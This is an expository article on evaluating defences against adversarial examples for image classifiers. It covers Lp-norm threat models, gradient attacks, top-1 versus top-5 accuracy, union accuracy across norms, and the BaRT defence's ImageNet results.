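# How top-k accuracy, single-norm attacks and missing ensemble attacks distort the evaluation of adversarial defences

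## What a robustness score measures

An adversarial example is an input deliberately altered slightly to make a machine-learning model get it wrong. In image recognition, the alteration can be too small to see. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, made a well-known image classifier fail by altering only the lowest-order bit of each pixel. Christian Szegedy and colleagues had described the effect in 2013, and researchers have since proposed many defences. These train the classifier differently or process an image before it reaches the classifier, and are intended to make such alterations harmless. A paper that proposes a defence usually supports it with one figure, the share of test images that the defended classifier still labels correctly under attack. The meaning of that figure depends on what counts as a correct label, which changes the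 attacker may make, and how good the attack is.

### The attacker's terms

A claim of robustness means little without a threat model, which specifies the kind of attacker the defence should withstand. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye et al., 2019) divides the threat model into the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities.

The attacker's capability is usually defined by one number, the budget ε (epsilon). The attacker starts from a test image x and may submit any image x′ whose distance from x is at most ε. If the classifier mislabels x′, then x′ is an adversarial example. Changes this small are assumed to leave the image's true class the same, so the classifier's label should not change either. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, a common budget lets every colour value change by up to 8 on a scale of 0 to 255.

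A white-box attacker has the whole model, including its parameters, while a black-box attacker has at most some training data or the right to send queries. Carlini and colleagues hold that in either case the attacker must know how the defence works. The defender may keep a small secret, such as random numbers drawn afresh for each image, provided the attacker knows their distribution. An adaptive attack is designed after the defence is fixed and with full knowledge of it, and they consider tests against anything less "of very limited utility".

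An untargeted attack succeeds if it produces any wrong label, whereas a targeted attack must produce a particular wrong label. Every targeted success is also an untargeted one, so a classifier that withstands all untargeted attacks also withstands all targeted ones. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) points out that papers proposing attacks therefore tend to run targeted ones, while papers proposing defences tend to run untargeted ones, because these choices make their claims stronger.

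### Three ways to measure a change

Most of the literature defines "distance" using a norm, a rule that measures the size of a list of pixel changes as a single number. For example, an image might have three pixels with brightness between 0 and 1. One attacker adds 0.1 to the first pixel, subtracts 0.2 from the second and adds 0.2 to the third. Another adds 0.3 to the first pixel and leaves the rest alone.

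| Change to the three pixels | L1: sum of absolute changes | L2: Euclidean length | L-infinity: largest single change |
|---|---|---|---|
| +0.1, −0.2, +0.2 | 0.5 | √(0.01 + 0.04 + 0.04) = 0.3 | 0.2 |
| +0.3, 0, 0 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

The two changes have the same L2 size, but an L-infinity budget of 0.25 allows only the first, and an L1 budget of 0.4 allows only the second. All three are Lp norms. An Lp norm is the p-th root of the sum of the absolute changes to the individual input values, each raised to the power p. L1 and L2 are the cases where p is 1 and 2, and L-infinity is the limit as p grows.

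Carlini and Wagner concede that no such measure matches human perception perfectly. The case for using norms anyway is that they make a claim precise enough to refute. Carlini and colleagues add that a defence that fails within a norm budget will almost certainly fail under more realistic conditions, though one that succeeds within it may still fail under those conditions. They also ask attackers to stay within the budget stated for a defence. If a paper claims robustness to L2 changes of up to 1.5, someone who fools the classifier with a small L-infinity change that exceeds the L2 limit has learned something useful about the system's practical value but has not refuted the paper's claim.

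### The attacks whose names recur

Most attacks on image classifiers use the gradient of a loss, a number that grows as the classifier's answer gets worse. For each pixel, the gradient gives the direction in which a small change would raise the loss and how quickly the loss would rise.

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes one step. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, move every pixel by the full budget, up or down according to the sign of its gradient:

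x′ = x + ε · sign(gradient of the loss at x)

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes little compute, and its inventors used it to support a theory about why adversarial examples exist. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, FGSM with a budget of 0.25 made one of their networks mislabel 89.4% of the altered images. Carlini and colleagues warn against using FGSM as the only test of a defence.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small gradient steps. After each step it projects the image back into the permitted region, which under L-infinity means clipping any pixel that has moved too far. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images and found that the final losses clustered tightly. They conjectured that no other attack relying on gradients alone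 would do much better.

*DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) has no fixed budget and searches for the smallest L2 change that flips the label. It treats the classifier as linear near the current image, steps to the nearest boundary with another class, and repeats until the label changes. The procedure is greedy and may miss the true minimum.

Carlini and Wagner's attack also looks for a small change, but it combines the loss and the size of the change in one formula. As Tramèr and colleagues write it, the attack maximises the loss minus λ times the size of the change, and a binary search over λ finds the smallest change that still works.

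Results from fixed-budget attacks and from attacks that minimise the change to an image can be converted into the same score. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (Dong, Fu and colleagues, 2019) defines accuracy under a fixed-budget attack as the share of test images that still get the true label after being attacked. It counts a minimising attack as failed if the change it finds exceeds the budget ε.

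### Adversarial training and gradient masking

The most direct defence, adversarial training, is to generate adversarial examples during training and teach the classifier their correct labels. Goodfellow and colleagues used it to cut their error rate on FGSM examples from 89.4% to 17.9%. Mądry and colleagues describe it as two nested problems. The inner problem is to find the allowed change with the highest loss, and the outer one is to adjust the network's parameters to make that loss as small as possible. Using PGD for the inner problem, they trained a CIFAR-10 network that kept 46% accuracy against their strongest white-box attacks. The same network scored 64% against weaker attacks, which were computed on other networks and then applied to this one, so the 18-point difference comes from the attacks and not from the defence.

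Some defences make the gradient useless to an attacker without removing the adversarial examples. This is called gradient masking, and adversarial training with a weak attack can produce it. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2017) found it in networks trained on adversarial examples made with a one-step attack.

Those networks had learned to make their own gradients less informative. One-step attacks computed on them mostly failed, yet one-step attacks transferred from a different network lowered accuracy more. This is a warning sign, because an attacker who knows more should never do worse. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) lists others: a one-step attack that beats a many-step one, random sampling that finds adversarial examples where gradient-based attacks find none, and an attack with no limit on perturbation size that still falls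 short of 100% success.

### Top-1 and top-5

Top-1 accuracy counts an image as correct only if the classifier gives its highest score to the true label, while top-5 accuracy requires only that the true label be among the five highest-scoring labels. Top-5 accuracy comes from ImageNet, a very large collection of labelled photographs, and from the yearly contest that used 1,000 of its classes.

*ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014) explains why the organisers allowed five guesses per image. Labelling every object in more than a million images would have cost too much, so each image carries one label. A photograph labelled "strawberry" may also show an apple, and an algorithm cannot tell which of the two it should name. Allowing five guesses removed the penalty for naming the apple first. The organisers also computed top-1 error, found that it ranked the contestants in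 the same order, and from 2012 used top-5 alone. The allowance seems small on ImageNet, where five labels are 0.5% of the 1,000 classes, but random guessing with five labels would score 50% on CIFAR-10, which has only ten classes.

Even on ordinary photographs, where no adversary chooses the errors, top-5 accuracy forgives more than naming a second object in the picture. Inception-v3, the ImageNet classifier that Athalye and colleagues used, reaches 78.0% top-1 and 93.9% top-5 accuracy on unaltered images. *From ImageNet to Image Classification* (2020) examines images where the true label is in a model's top five but not first. For recent models, human annotators saw two distinct objects, one matching the true label and one matching the model's first choice, in only about 20% of these images, and much of the rest may be plain error.

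Top-1 accuracy can be too strict. *Automated Classification of Model Errors on ImageNet* (2024) found that missing labels for other objects in the picture explain up to 60% of models' top-1 errors. Athalye and colleagues also doubt that mistaking a German shepherd for a Doberman is a meaningful failure. On ImageNet, they kept top-1 accuracy but made the attack harder by requiring it to produce a randomly chosen target class.

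### Why any attack gives only an upper bound

Robust accuracy is the share of test images that the classifier still gets right under the worst change within the budget. Computing it exactly would mean checking every permitted version of every image, which is usually infeasible, so researchers run an attack instead. A successful attack proves that the classifier can be fooled on that image, but a failed attack may have missed an adversarial example. If the classifier still gets 600 of 1,000 images right under attack, its robust accuracy is at most 60%, and a better attack can only lower that upper bound. A lower bound requires a mathematical proof, which Carlini and Wagner call substantially more difficult in practice.

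Athalye and colleagues point out that an attacker needs only one attack that works, while a defender has to show that no attack can succeed. Defensive distillation, which retrains a network on the softened outputs of an earlier one, had cut the success rate of existing attacks from 95% to 0.5%. Carlini and Wagner then wrote new attacks that succeeded on every image, which showed that the network had been just as vulnerable when the measured rate was 0.5%.

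Weak attacks also make undefended networks look more robust than they are. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found that DeepFool could fool GoogLeNet, an ImageNet classifier, with an average change of 0.19% of the image's L2 length, while FGSM needed 4.7%. The network therefore looks about 25 times as robust under FGSM as under DeepFool, although part of that gap arises because FGSM limits changes in L-infinity and the comparison measures them in L2.

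### Three things called an ensemble attack

An attacker can improve on a single attack by combining several things, and the literature uses the word "ensemble" whichever things they are.

Some defences make random choices at test time, for instance by resizing and padding each image at random. A vanilla attack ignores the defence and targets the bare classifier. A single-pattern attack takes the defence into account but fixes one setting of its randomness, so its adversarial examples may fail under the next setting. An ensemble-pattern attack looks for one altered image that fools the classifier across a fixed set of several settings. Expectation over Transformation (EOT) instead draws fresh settings at every step and uses the average of their gradients to update the image. A huge number of possible settings offers less protection than it seems to. Carlini and colleagues note that an image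 that is consistently adversarial over a moderate number of settings often works on the others too.

An attack ensemble runs several attack algorithms on each image and counts the image as misclassified if any of them succeeds. Suppose one attack fools the classifier on images 1 to 3 out of ten, and another on images 3 to 5. Each attack alone leaves 70% accuracy, but the classifier is right under both attacks on only five images, so the ensemble score is 50%. Carlini and colleagues recommend this image-by-image count, but observe that the strongest single attack often gives a similar score. If every algorithm ignores a defence's randomness, running more of them does not correct the omission.

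Attackers who cannot see inside their target model can compute adversarial examples on their own models and rely on transfer, the tendency of an image that fools one model to fool another. Transfer rates range from a few percent to almost 100%, according to *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (2018), and an image that fools an ensemble of several models is more likely to fool an unknown one. *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks* (2016) tested such ensembles with five models, treating each in turn as the unseen target and computing the examples on the other four. Untargeted examples made this way transferred almost perfectly.

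The meaning of a defence paper's headline figure depends on how the paper counts correct answers and which attacks it uses. An image may count as correct only when the true label is ranked first, or whenever it is among the top five. Attacks differ in the norms and budgets that limit their changes to the image. If the defence makes random choices, some attacks may account for them, or every attack may assume one fixed setting or no defence at all.

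## What follows from the definitions alone

By definition, counting a prediction as correct when the true label is among the top five cannot lower a defence's score, and adding attacks or norms to the test cannot raise it. The size of the change depends on the classifier, but small worked examples show the largest and smallest possible changes. There is also a theorem that, on some data, no classifier can do well under both L-infinity and L1 attacks.

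### When a top-1 or top-5 attack succeeds

A classifier gives every possible label a score and ranks the labels by it. A top-1 attack succeeds if it finds a permitted image x′ on which at least one wrong label beats the true one:

highest score of any wrong label at x′ > score of the true label at x′

A top-5 attack has to put five wrong labels above the true one:

fifth-highest score among the wrong labels at x′ > score of the true label at x′

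*Geometry-Inspired Top-k Adversarial Perturbations* (Tursynbek, Petiushko and Oseledets, 2020) gives equivalent conditions, except that it starts from the label the classifier gave the unaltered image, which is the true label whenever the classifier was right. If an image has several true labels, the untargeted attack in *TkML-AP* (2021) has to push all of them out of the top k.

Suppose the true label scores 9 and the five best wrong labels score 8, 6, 5, 4 and 3. The top-1 attack has to close a gap of 1, and the top-5 attack a gap of 6. The top-5 attack must also lift all five wrong labels past the true one with a single change to the image. DeepFool, which steps towards the nearest boundary with another class, is badly suited to this because a step towards one boundary can lead away from another. Tursynbek and colleagues observe that it usually just swaps the two leading labels, so the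 true label stays in the top k. Their attack, kFool, takes the directions to the k nearest boundaries, scales them to equal length and moves the image along their sum. It repeats this until the true label leaves the top k.

### Why top-5 figures are never lower

For a fixed norm and budget, a paper might report any of three figures for the same classifier and test images. It might run a top-1 attack and count how often the true label is still in the top five. It might report worst-case top-5 accuracy, the share of images on which no permitted change pushes the true label out of the top five. Or it might report worst-case top-1 accuracy, which is the usual robust accuracy. These figures always come in the same order:

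top-5 accuracy under a top-1 attack ≥ worst-case top-5 accuracy ≥ worst-case top-1 accuracy

Both inequalities hold for each image. If no permitted change can push the true label out of the top five, neither can the change that the top-1 attack found. A true label that stays in first place under every permitted change also stays in the top five.

Top-5 accuracy under a top-1 attack can exceed both top-1 accuracy and worst-case top-5 accuracy by as much as 100 percentage points. Suppose the attack moves the true label to second place on every image. Top-1 accuracy is then 0% and top-5 accuracy is 100%. If no permitted change could have pushed the true label any lower, worst-case top-5 accuracy is also 100%. If another change within the same budget could have pushed it to sixth place on every image, worst-case top-5 accuracy is 0%. A paper would report 100% top-5 accuracy in both cases. A low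 figure is more informative, because if top-5 accuracy is 20% under even one permitted attack, worst-case top-1 accuracy is at most 20%.

The same ordering appears when robustness is proved instead of tested with an attack. *Certified Robustness for Top-k Predictions against Adversarial Perturbations via Randomized Smoothing* (2019) reports approximate certified accuracies on ImageNet of 46.6% for top-1, 57.8% for top-3 and 62.8% for top-5, for perturbations with an L2 norm below 0.5.

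If a classifier ranks the classes in the same order for every image, no attack in any norm can lower its accuracy. On a test set with equally many images of each class, it scores exactly at chance, which is 0.1% top-1 and 0.5% top-5 with 1,000 classes, and 10% top-1 and 50% top-5 with ten. A top-5 accuracy of 50% under attack is therefore no evidence of robustness on CIFAR-10, while on ImageNet it is a hundred times the chance level.

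Top-k scoring can still be the right choice for some tasks. Leino and Fredrikson (2021), in *Relaxing Local Robustness*, defend it for photographs that show two kinds of object and for understandable mistakes, such as taking a leopard for a jaguar. But they define "top-k robust" differently, requiring the whole set of k leading labels to stay the same under every permitted change, because any of those labels could be correct and a classifier in use has no true label to check against.

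Under that definition, the ordering no longer holds. Suppose three labels score 9, 5 and 4.8, and the attacker can move each score by up to 1. The top label stays first, but the other two can swap places, so the classifier is top-1 robust on this image but not top-2 robust. Leino and Fredrikson therefore propose a relaxed version, which requires only that the set of top k labels stay the same for at least one k up to a chosen maximum. The inequalities above apply to papers whose criterion is whether the true label stays in the top k, which is what top-k accuracy measures.

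### The worst attack on each image

When a paper runs several attacks, the combined result depends on the order of operations. Suppose a paper runs three attacks, each in a different norm, on ten images, and each attack fools the classifier on a different three.

| | Images 1–3 | Images 4–6 | Images 7–9 | Image 10 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 attack | wrong | right | right | right | 70% |
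| L2 attack | right | wrong | right | right | 70% |
| L-infinity attack | right | right | wrong | right | 70% |
| Worst attack on each image | wrong | wrong | wrong | right | 10% |

The average accuracy over the three attacks is 70%, and so is the lowest accuracy under any single attack. But if an attacker can try all three on each image and keep whichever works, the classifier is right on only one image in ten. This is the union accuracy, which is counted image by image, as for an attack ensemble, but across attacks in different norms. The lowest single accuracy is higher because it uses the same attack for every image.

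In *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, Tramèr and Boneh (2019) define two error rates. The first is the average of the error rates under the separate perturbation types. The second is the error rate against an attacker who picks the worst perturbation of any type for each input. They consider the average the clearest measure of a trade-off between types, and the worst case more natural for security. The worst-case error is never below the average, so any lower bound they prove for the average also applies to the worst case.

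The separate accuracies put only loose limits on union accuracy. As *S2O* (2026) notes, union accuracy cannot exceed the lowest accuracy in any single norm. The two are equal if the strongest attack succeeds on every image that any other attack succeeds on. If the attacks succeed on entirely different images, their error rates add up, to a maximum of 100%. *Towards Generalized Certified Robustness with Multi-Norm Training* (2024) contrasts the same two extremes for a pair of norms. In the ten-image example, the three error rates of 30% allow a union error anywhere from 30% to 90%, and it is 90% because each attack succeeds on different images.

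In practice the limits can be too wide to be useful. Croce and Hein (2021), in *Adversarial Robustness against Multiple and Single lp-Threat Models via Quick Fine-Tuning*, trained a CIFAR-10 network on L2 adversarial examples and measured accuracies of 27.3% under L-infinity attacks, 68.7% under L2 and 25.3% under L1. These figures allow any union accuracy from 0% to 25.3%. Croce and Hein counted image by image and found 20.9%.

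Average accuracy can also rank two defences in the wrong order. In the same experiments, one network was trained on attacks in all three norms at once, and another only on whichever attack was worst for each image. The first had slightly higher average accuracy over the norms (53.8% against 53.4%) but lower union accuracy (40.1% against 44.0%). Jiang and Singh (2024) argue in *RAMP* that this happens because training on the average does not penalise the worst case.

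Union accuracy is still the standard strict measure. *Robust CurveMoE* (2026) defines it as the fraction of samples that remain correctly classified under all of the L1, L2 and L-infinity attacks. *Auto-ART* (2026) compares ten models from RobustBench, a public collection of robust classifiers. Their accuracy averaged over several norms was 12.3 percentage points below their L-infinity accuracy, and their worst-case accuracy was 23.5 points below it, so the average captured only about half of the worst-case drop.

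### Three budgets that do not contain one another

Testing several norms would be unnecessary if one norm's budget allowed every change that the others allow. Researchers use the word "ball" for the set of changes a budget allows, whatever the set's shape. If the L1 ball lay inside the L-infinity ball, a classifier robust to every change in the L-infinity ball would also be robust to every change in the L1 ball.

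A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 values, which researchers usually scale to between 0 and 1. Croce and Hein, and Jiang and Singh, use the common budgets of 12 for L1, 0.5 for L2 and 8/255, or about 0.031, for L-infinity. Four simple changes to an image are enough to show that none of the balls these budgets define contains another.

| Change to the image | L1 length (budget 12) | L2 length (budget 0.5) | L-infinity length (budget 0.031) |
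|---|---|---|---|
| Every value by 8/255 | 96.4, over | 1.74, over | 0.031, within |
| One value by 0.5 | 0.5, within | 0.5, within | 0.5, over |
| Every value by 0.009 | 27.7, over | 0.5, within | 0.009, within |
| One value by 1 | 1, within | 1, over | 1, over |

Changing every value by 8/255 uses the whole L-infinity budget, but the change has an L2 length of √3,072 × 8/255, over three times the L2 budget, and an L1 length eight times the L1 budget. The L-infinity ball therefore fits inside neither of the others. Changing a single value by 0.5 is allowed under L1 and L2 but is about 16 times the L-infinity budget, so neither of those balls fits inside the L-infinity ball. The L1 and L2 balls don't fit inside each other either, because a faint change to every value can use the whole L2 budget and still be more than twice the L1 budget, while switching one value from 0 to 1 uses a small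 part of the L1 budget but is twice the L2 budget.

Croce and Hein (2019) show in *Provable robustness against all adversarial lp-perturbations for p ≥ 1* that, for an image with d values and p smaller than q, neither ball contains the other if the Lp budget is larger than the Lq budget but smaller than d^(1/p − 1/q) times it. With an L-infinity budget of 8/255 on CIFAR-10, the L1 budget must lie between 0.031 and 96.4, and the L2 budget between 0.031 and 1.74. With an L2 budget of 0.5, the L1 budget must lie between 0.5 and 27.7. The common budgets fall within all three ranges.

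*S2O* reports results for an L-infinity budget of 2/255 alongside an L2 budget of 0.5. Changing every value by 2/255 produces a change with an L2 length of 0.43, so the L-infinity ball lies inside the L2 ball. A classifier that is robust to every change within the L2 budget is therefore also robust to every change within the L-infinity budget, and the L-infinity test is useful only for catching failures that the L2 attack missed.

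Robustness in two of the norms does not guarantee it in the remaining one either. Suppose a classifier withstands every change in the L1 ball and every change in the L-infinity ball. Croce and Hein's 2019 paper works out the shortest change that could still fool it. In L2 its length is

√(ε∞² + (ε₁ − ε∞)² / (d − 1))

where ε₁ and ε∞ are the two budgets. With the common CIFAR-10 budgets this is about 0.218. Such a change moves one value by 8/255 and each of the other 3,071 by about 1/255, which brings it to the edge of both balls at once. Anything slightly larger is outside both. The L1 and L-infinity guarantees together therefore cover L2 changes only up to 0.218, less than half the usual L2 budget.

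Linear classifiers are an exception because their decision boundaries are flat. If both balls lie on the correct side of a flat boundary, so does every weighted average of a change from one ball and a change from the other. The guarantee therefore covers the set of all such averages, which is the convex hull of the two balls. Croce and Hein's formula for the largest L2 ball inside the hull gives a radius of about 0.614, although their 2021 paper prints 0.6178. Both values are larger than the usual 0.5.

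Many neural networks are piecewise linear, so Croce and Hein conjecture that the result holds approximately for them. To test this, they trained CIFAR-10 networks with several pairs of L1 and L-infinity budgets, chosen to give roughly the same L2 radius under the hull formula. The networks had similar L2 robustness, which supports the conjecture for networks trained against both norms but does not guarantee that it holds for other defences.

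Attacks find their examples in the parts of the balls that do not overlap. In Croce and Hein's 2019 experiments on normally trained models, no adversarial example found by an L1 attack lay in the L-infinity ball, and none found by an L-infinity attack lay in the L1 ball. An L-infinity attack might well fool the same classifier on the same photograph as an L1 attack, but it would change the photograph differently.

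### Mutually exclusive perturbations

The geometry shows that robustness to L-infinity attacks proves little about robustness to L1 attacks, but not whether a classifier could be robust to both. Tramèr and Boneh proved in their Theorem 1 that no classifier can be for one simple task. They call the two perturbation types mutually exclusive, meaning that robustness to one implies vulnerability to the other.

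The task, which they took from earlier work by Tsipras and colleagues, is to guess a label y that is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The classifier sees two kinds of feature:

- One strong feature, x₀, equals y with probability p₀ and −y otherwise.
- There are also d weak features. Each is a random number from a normal distribution with standard deviation 1 and mean η if the label is +1, or −η if it is −1. Here η = α/√d, where α is a fixed constant, so η becomes very small when there are many weak features.

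Once the label is fixed, the features are independent of one another.

Suppose d = 10,000 and α = 2, so η = 0.02. A single weak feature is almost useless, because its sign matches the label only 50.8% of the time. But the sum of all 10,000 has a mean of 200 or −200, depending on the label, and a standard deviation of 100, so its sign matches the label 97.7% of the time. Let p₀ also be 97.7%, so that the strong feature is as informative as all the weak ones together.

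In Theorem 1, the attacker has either an L-infinity budget of 2η, here 0.04, or an L1 budget of 2. The L-infinity attacker can shift every weak feature by 0.04 but can hardly move the strong feature. The L1 attacker can flip the strong feature from +1 to −1, which uses its whole budget. If it applies that budget to the weak features instead, their sum changes by only 2 out of a typical 200.

Two classifiers show the effect. One answers with the sign of the strong feature, and the other with the sign of the sum of the weak features. With the numbers above, their accuracies are:

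| Classifier | No attack | L-infinity attack (0.04) | L1 attack (2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign of the strong feature | 97.7% | 97.7% | 0% |
| Sign of the sum of the weak features | 97.7% | 2.3% | 97.6% |

A paper that tested the strong-feature classifier only under L-infinity would correctly report that the attack does not reduce its accuracy, even though the same classifier gets every input wrong under L1.

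The pattern follows from a general rule for linear classifiers, which Croce and Hein's 2019 paper also uses. The size of the smallest change that flips the answer is the classifier's margin divided by a measure of its weights. This measure is the sum of the absolute weights for L-infinity changes and the largest absolute weight for L1 changes. The strong-feature classifier has a margin of 1 and a single weight of 1, so its distance to a mistake is 1 in both norms, which is far beyond the L-infinity budget of 0.04 but within the L1 budget of 2. The weak-feature classifier has a typical margin of 200 and 10,000 weights of 1, so its distance is typically 0.02 in L-infinity, which is within the budget, and 200 in L1, which is far outside it. A classifier is therefore open to L1 attacks if it relies on a few features and to L-infinity attacks if it relies on many.

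Tramèr and Boneh prove that no classifier can do well under both attacks, even one that combines the two kinds of feature. Their proof needs only one fixed attack in each norm.

1. The L-infinity attacker shifts every weak feature by 2η against the label, so their mean changes from η to −η or the reverse. The weak features now look exactly as they would for the opposite label, and the strong feature still looks as it should.
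2. The L1 attacker flips the sign of the strong feature. The strong feature now looks as it would for the opposite label, and the weak features still look as they should.
3. An input with label +1 under the L-infinity attack therefore has a strong feature typical of +1 and weak features typical of −1. An input with label −1 under the L1 attack has exactly the same distribution. Let p be the probability that the classifier answers +1 on such inputs.
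4. In the same way, label −1 under the L-infinity attack and label +1 under the L1 attack both produce a strong feature typical of −1 and weak features typical of +1. Let q be the probability that the classifier answers +1 on these.

Because the two labels are equally likely, the accuracies are

under the L-infinity attack: ½p + ½(1 − q)

under the L1 attack: ½q + ½(1 − p)

and they add up to exactly 1, whatever p and q are. The two error rates therefore also add up to 1, and their average is one half. The best possible attacks within these budgets can only do more damage than these two, so the average error over L-infinity and L1 attacks is at least one half for every classifier. A classifier that always answers +1 already achieves one half under both.

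If a classifier for this task has 90% accuracy under the L-infinity attack, its accuracy under the L1 attack is at most 10%. The proof applies to any classifier, so a larger network, more training data or adversarial training on both attacks would not raise this limit.

Tramèr and Boneh prove a similar result for L-infinity changes combined with small rotations and shifts of the image. In a slightly altered version of the task, they let the attacker move the strong feature to any of 49 positions, which corresponds to shifting an image by up to three pixels in each direction. One classifier can keep its error below 10% under the L-infinity attack, and a different one can do so under the shifts. They estimate that any single classifier has an average error of at least about 42.5% over the two attacks.

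### From the theorem to photographs

Theorem 1 depends on its budgets, so two norms that are mutually exclusive at one pair of budgets may be compatible at another. The theorem's L-infinity budget of 2η is just large enough to make the weak features look exactly like those of the other class. Tramèr and Boneh also consider an L-infinity budget of 1.5η and an L1 budget of 3, with α = 2 and at least 200 weak features. Some of the evidence in the weak features then remains after the L-infinity attack, and they construct a classifier that is right at least 65% of the time even when the attacker may choose the norm for each input. The classifier uses only the sign of the strong feature, not its magnitude, which limits what the L1 attacker can gain by changing it.

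Union accuracy does not measure robustness to an attacker who mixes the two types of change, using part of each budget on the same input. In the same example, two-thirds of the L-infinity budget and one-third of the L1 budget are enough to bring the strong feature and the mean of every weak feature to 0. The input then carries no information about the label, so every classifier's accuracy falls to 50%. For linear classifiers, Tramèr and Boneh show that mixing L-infinity and L1 changes gives the attacker no advantage over choosing one. The convex-hull argument applies again, because the mixtures are the weighted averages that make up the hull. For other classifiers, robustness to each norm separately does not guarantee robustness to a mixture.

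Photographs differ from the task in a more basic way, because researchers choose the attack budgets so that a person can still see what the picture shows. After the attacks in the proof, even a perfect observer who did not know which attack had been used could only guess the label. If a person can still label photographs correctly under both attacks, the theorem's conclusion cannot apply to every possible classifier of photographs, but it could still apply to the features that existing networks rely on.

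Tramèr and Boneh also caution that distributions like theirs are much simpler than real data and are not necessarily evidence that adversarial examples are inevitable in practice. They hypothesize that current models are vulnerable because they learn superficial statistics of the data that share some properties with these simple distributions. Their networks, trained on MNIST and CIFAR-10 against several attacks at once, showed a trade-off between robustness to different attack types, but robustness to one type did not rule out robustness to another.

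Other researchers have looked for limits that apply to every classifier on more realistic data. *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness for Multiclass Classification with General Loss Functions* (2025) describes a growing literature on such limits, including algorithms that compute them using optimal transport, the mathematics of finding the most efficient way to move one distribution onto another. The idea behind step 3 of the proof also applies here. If an attacker can turn two differently labelled images into the same image, any classifier must get at least one of them wrong.

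So far, limits that come from the data alone do not seem to explain how vulnerable real networks are. *Empirically Measuring Concentration* (2019) presents a search, on MNIST and CIFAR-10, for regions that could contain a classifier's mistakes and that an attacker could reach from as few images as possible. The best robust classifiers had a much higher error under L2 attacks than a classifier whose mistakes filled these regions would have. Much of their error therefore seems to come from the classifiers themselves and could in principle be reduced. However, the comparison covers one norm at a time, so it does not show whether a single classifier could approach the limits in several norms at once.

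## Experiments that report both top-1 and top-5 accuracy

Two defences for ImageNet classifiers have reported results for both top-1 and top-5 accuracy under the same attacks, which show how much the choice of metric matters. For the first, top-5 accuracy does not reflect most of the damage the attack does or most of the benefit of strengthening the defence. For the second, which version of the defence is better depends on the metric.

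### Barrage of Random Transforms

Blurring, compressing or cropping an image before classifying it might remove an adversarial perturbation. Researchers had tried many such transformations as defences, but attackers had defeated them. In *Barrage of Random Transforms for Adversarially Robust Defense*, Raff, Sylvester and colleagues (2019) asked whether combining many of these weak defences at random would make a strong one. They called the combined defence BaRT.

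*Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2023) describes BaRT as having 25 transformations in ten groups, which include JPEG noise, swirling, zooming, denoising and changes of contrast or colour. For each image, BaRT picks k transformations at random, draws random settings for each, and applies them in random order before the network classifies the result. The network also sees transformed images during training, so it learns to recognise objects in them.

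The number of possible sequences grows very quickly with the number of transformations, k. By the textbook's formula, n!/(n − k)!, there are about 6.4 million ways to choose and order five transformations out of 25, and about 12 trillion for ten, not counting their random settings.

An attacker has to handle both this randomness and transformations, such as JPEG compression, that involve rounding and so have no useful gradient. According to *Beware the Black-Box* (2020), the original BaRT paper tested FGSM, PGD and a combined attack that addresses both problems, but no black-box attack. The combined attack uses Expectation over Transformation (EoT) for the randomness, with 10 or 40 draws at each step, and backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA) for the rounding. For BPDA, the attacker trains a small neural network to imitate each transformation, runs the real transformation to get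 the classifier's answer, and uses the imitation only to compute the gradient.

Raff and colleagues tested L-infinity budgets of up to 32 on the 0 to 255 scale, four times the common budget of 8. BaRT's accuracy falls only a little as the budget grows, and even at 32 the attack does not bring it to zero. Mucsányi and colleagues count this in BaRT's favour, but it may also mean that the attack is failing to use the larger budget, because an attacker who can change every pixel four times as much should do considerably better.

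### The ImageNet results

NVIDIA's own account of the work, *Combating Adversarial Attacks with a Barrage of Random Transforms (BaRT)*, gives these accuracies on ImageNet but does not state the attack budget.

| Model | Top-1, unaltered images | Top-5, unaltered images | Top-1, attacked | Top-5, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 | 78% | 94% | 0.7% | 4.4% |
| Inception-v3, adversarially trained | 78% | 94% | 1.5% | 5.5% |
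| ResNet50 | 76% | 93% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| ResNet50 with BaRT, 5 transformations | 65% | 85% | 16% | 51% |
| ResNet50 with BaRT, 10 transformations | 65% | 85% | 36% | 57% |

With five transformations, the attack lowers top-1 accuracy from 65% to 16%, a relative drop of three-quarters, and top-5 accuracy from 85% to 51%, a relative drop of two-fifths. Someone who saw only the top-5 figures would conclude that the defended classifier still works on most of the images it handled before the attack.

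Doubling the number of transformations from five to ten raises attacked top-1 accuracy from 16% to 36%, but raises top-5 accuracy by only six points. A reader who saw only the top-5 figures might reasonably decide that the extra five transformations were hardly worth adding.

Subtracting top-1 from top-5 accuracy shows where the true label ends up:

| BaRT classifier | True label first | True label second to fifth | True label below fifth |
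|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered images | 65% | 20% | 15% |
| Attacked, 5 transformations | 16% | 35% | 49% |
| Attacked, 10 transformations | 36% | 21% | 43% |

On unaltered images, about a quarter of the answers that top-5 accuracy counts as correct have the true label in second to fifth place. Under attack with five transformations, more than two-thirds do. Increasing the number of transformations from five to ten mainly raises the share of images with the true label in first place and lowers the share with it in second to fifth place. Top-5 accuracy does not reflect this shift because it counts both groups as correct.

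Part of the top-1 gain may come from a weak attack rather than from robustness. Raff and colleagues found that the directions of successive PGD steps became less aligned as the number of transformations grew. The average absolute cosine similarity, which is 1 for parallel steps and 0 for perpendicular ones, was 0.066 with five transformations and 0.016 with ten. They infer that no single perturbation can fool the classifier under so many transformations. But an attack that averages too few random draws would also take steps in unrelated directions, even if a good perturbation existed, so the measurement is consistent with either a stronger defence or a noisier attack. Sitawarin, Golan-Strieb and Wagner (2022) later found in *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses* that the original attack was too weak.

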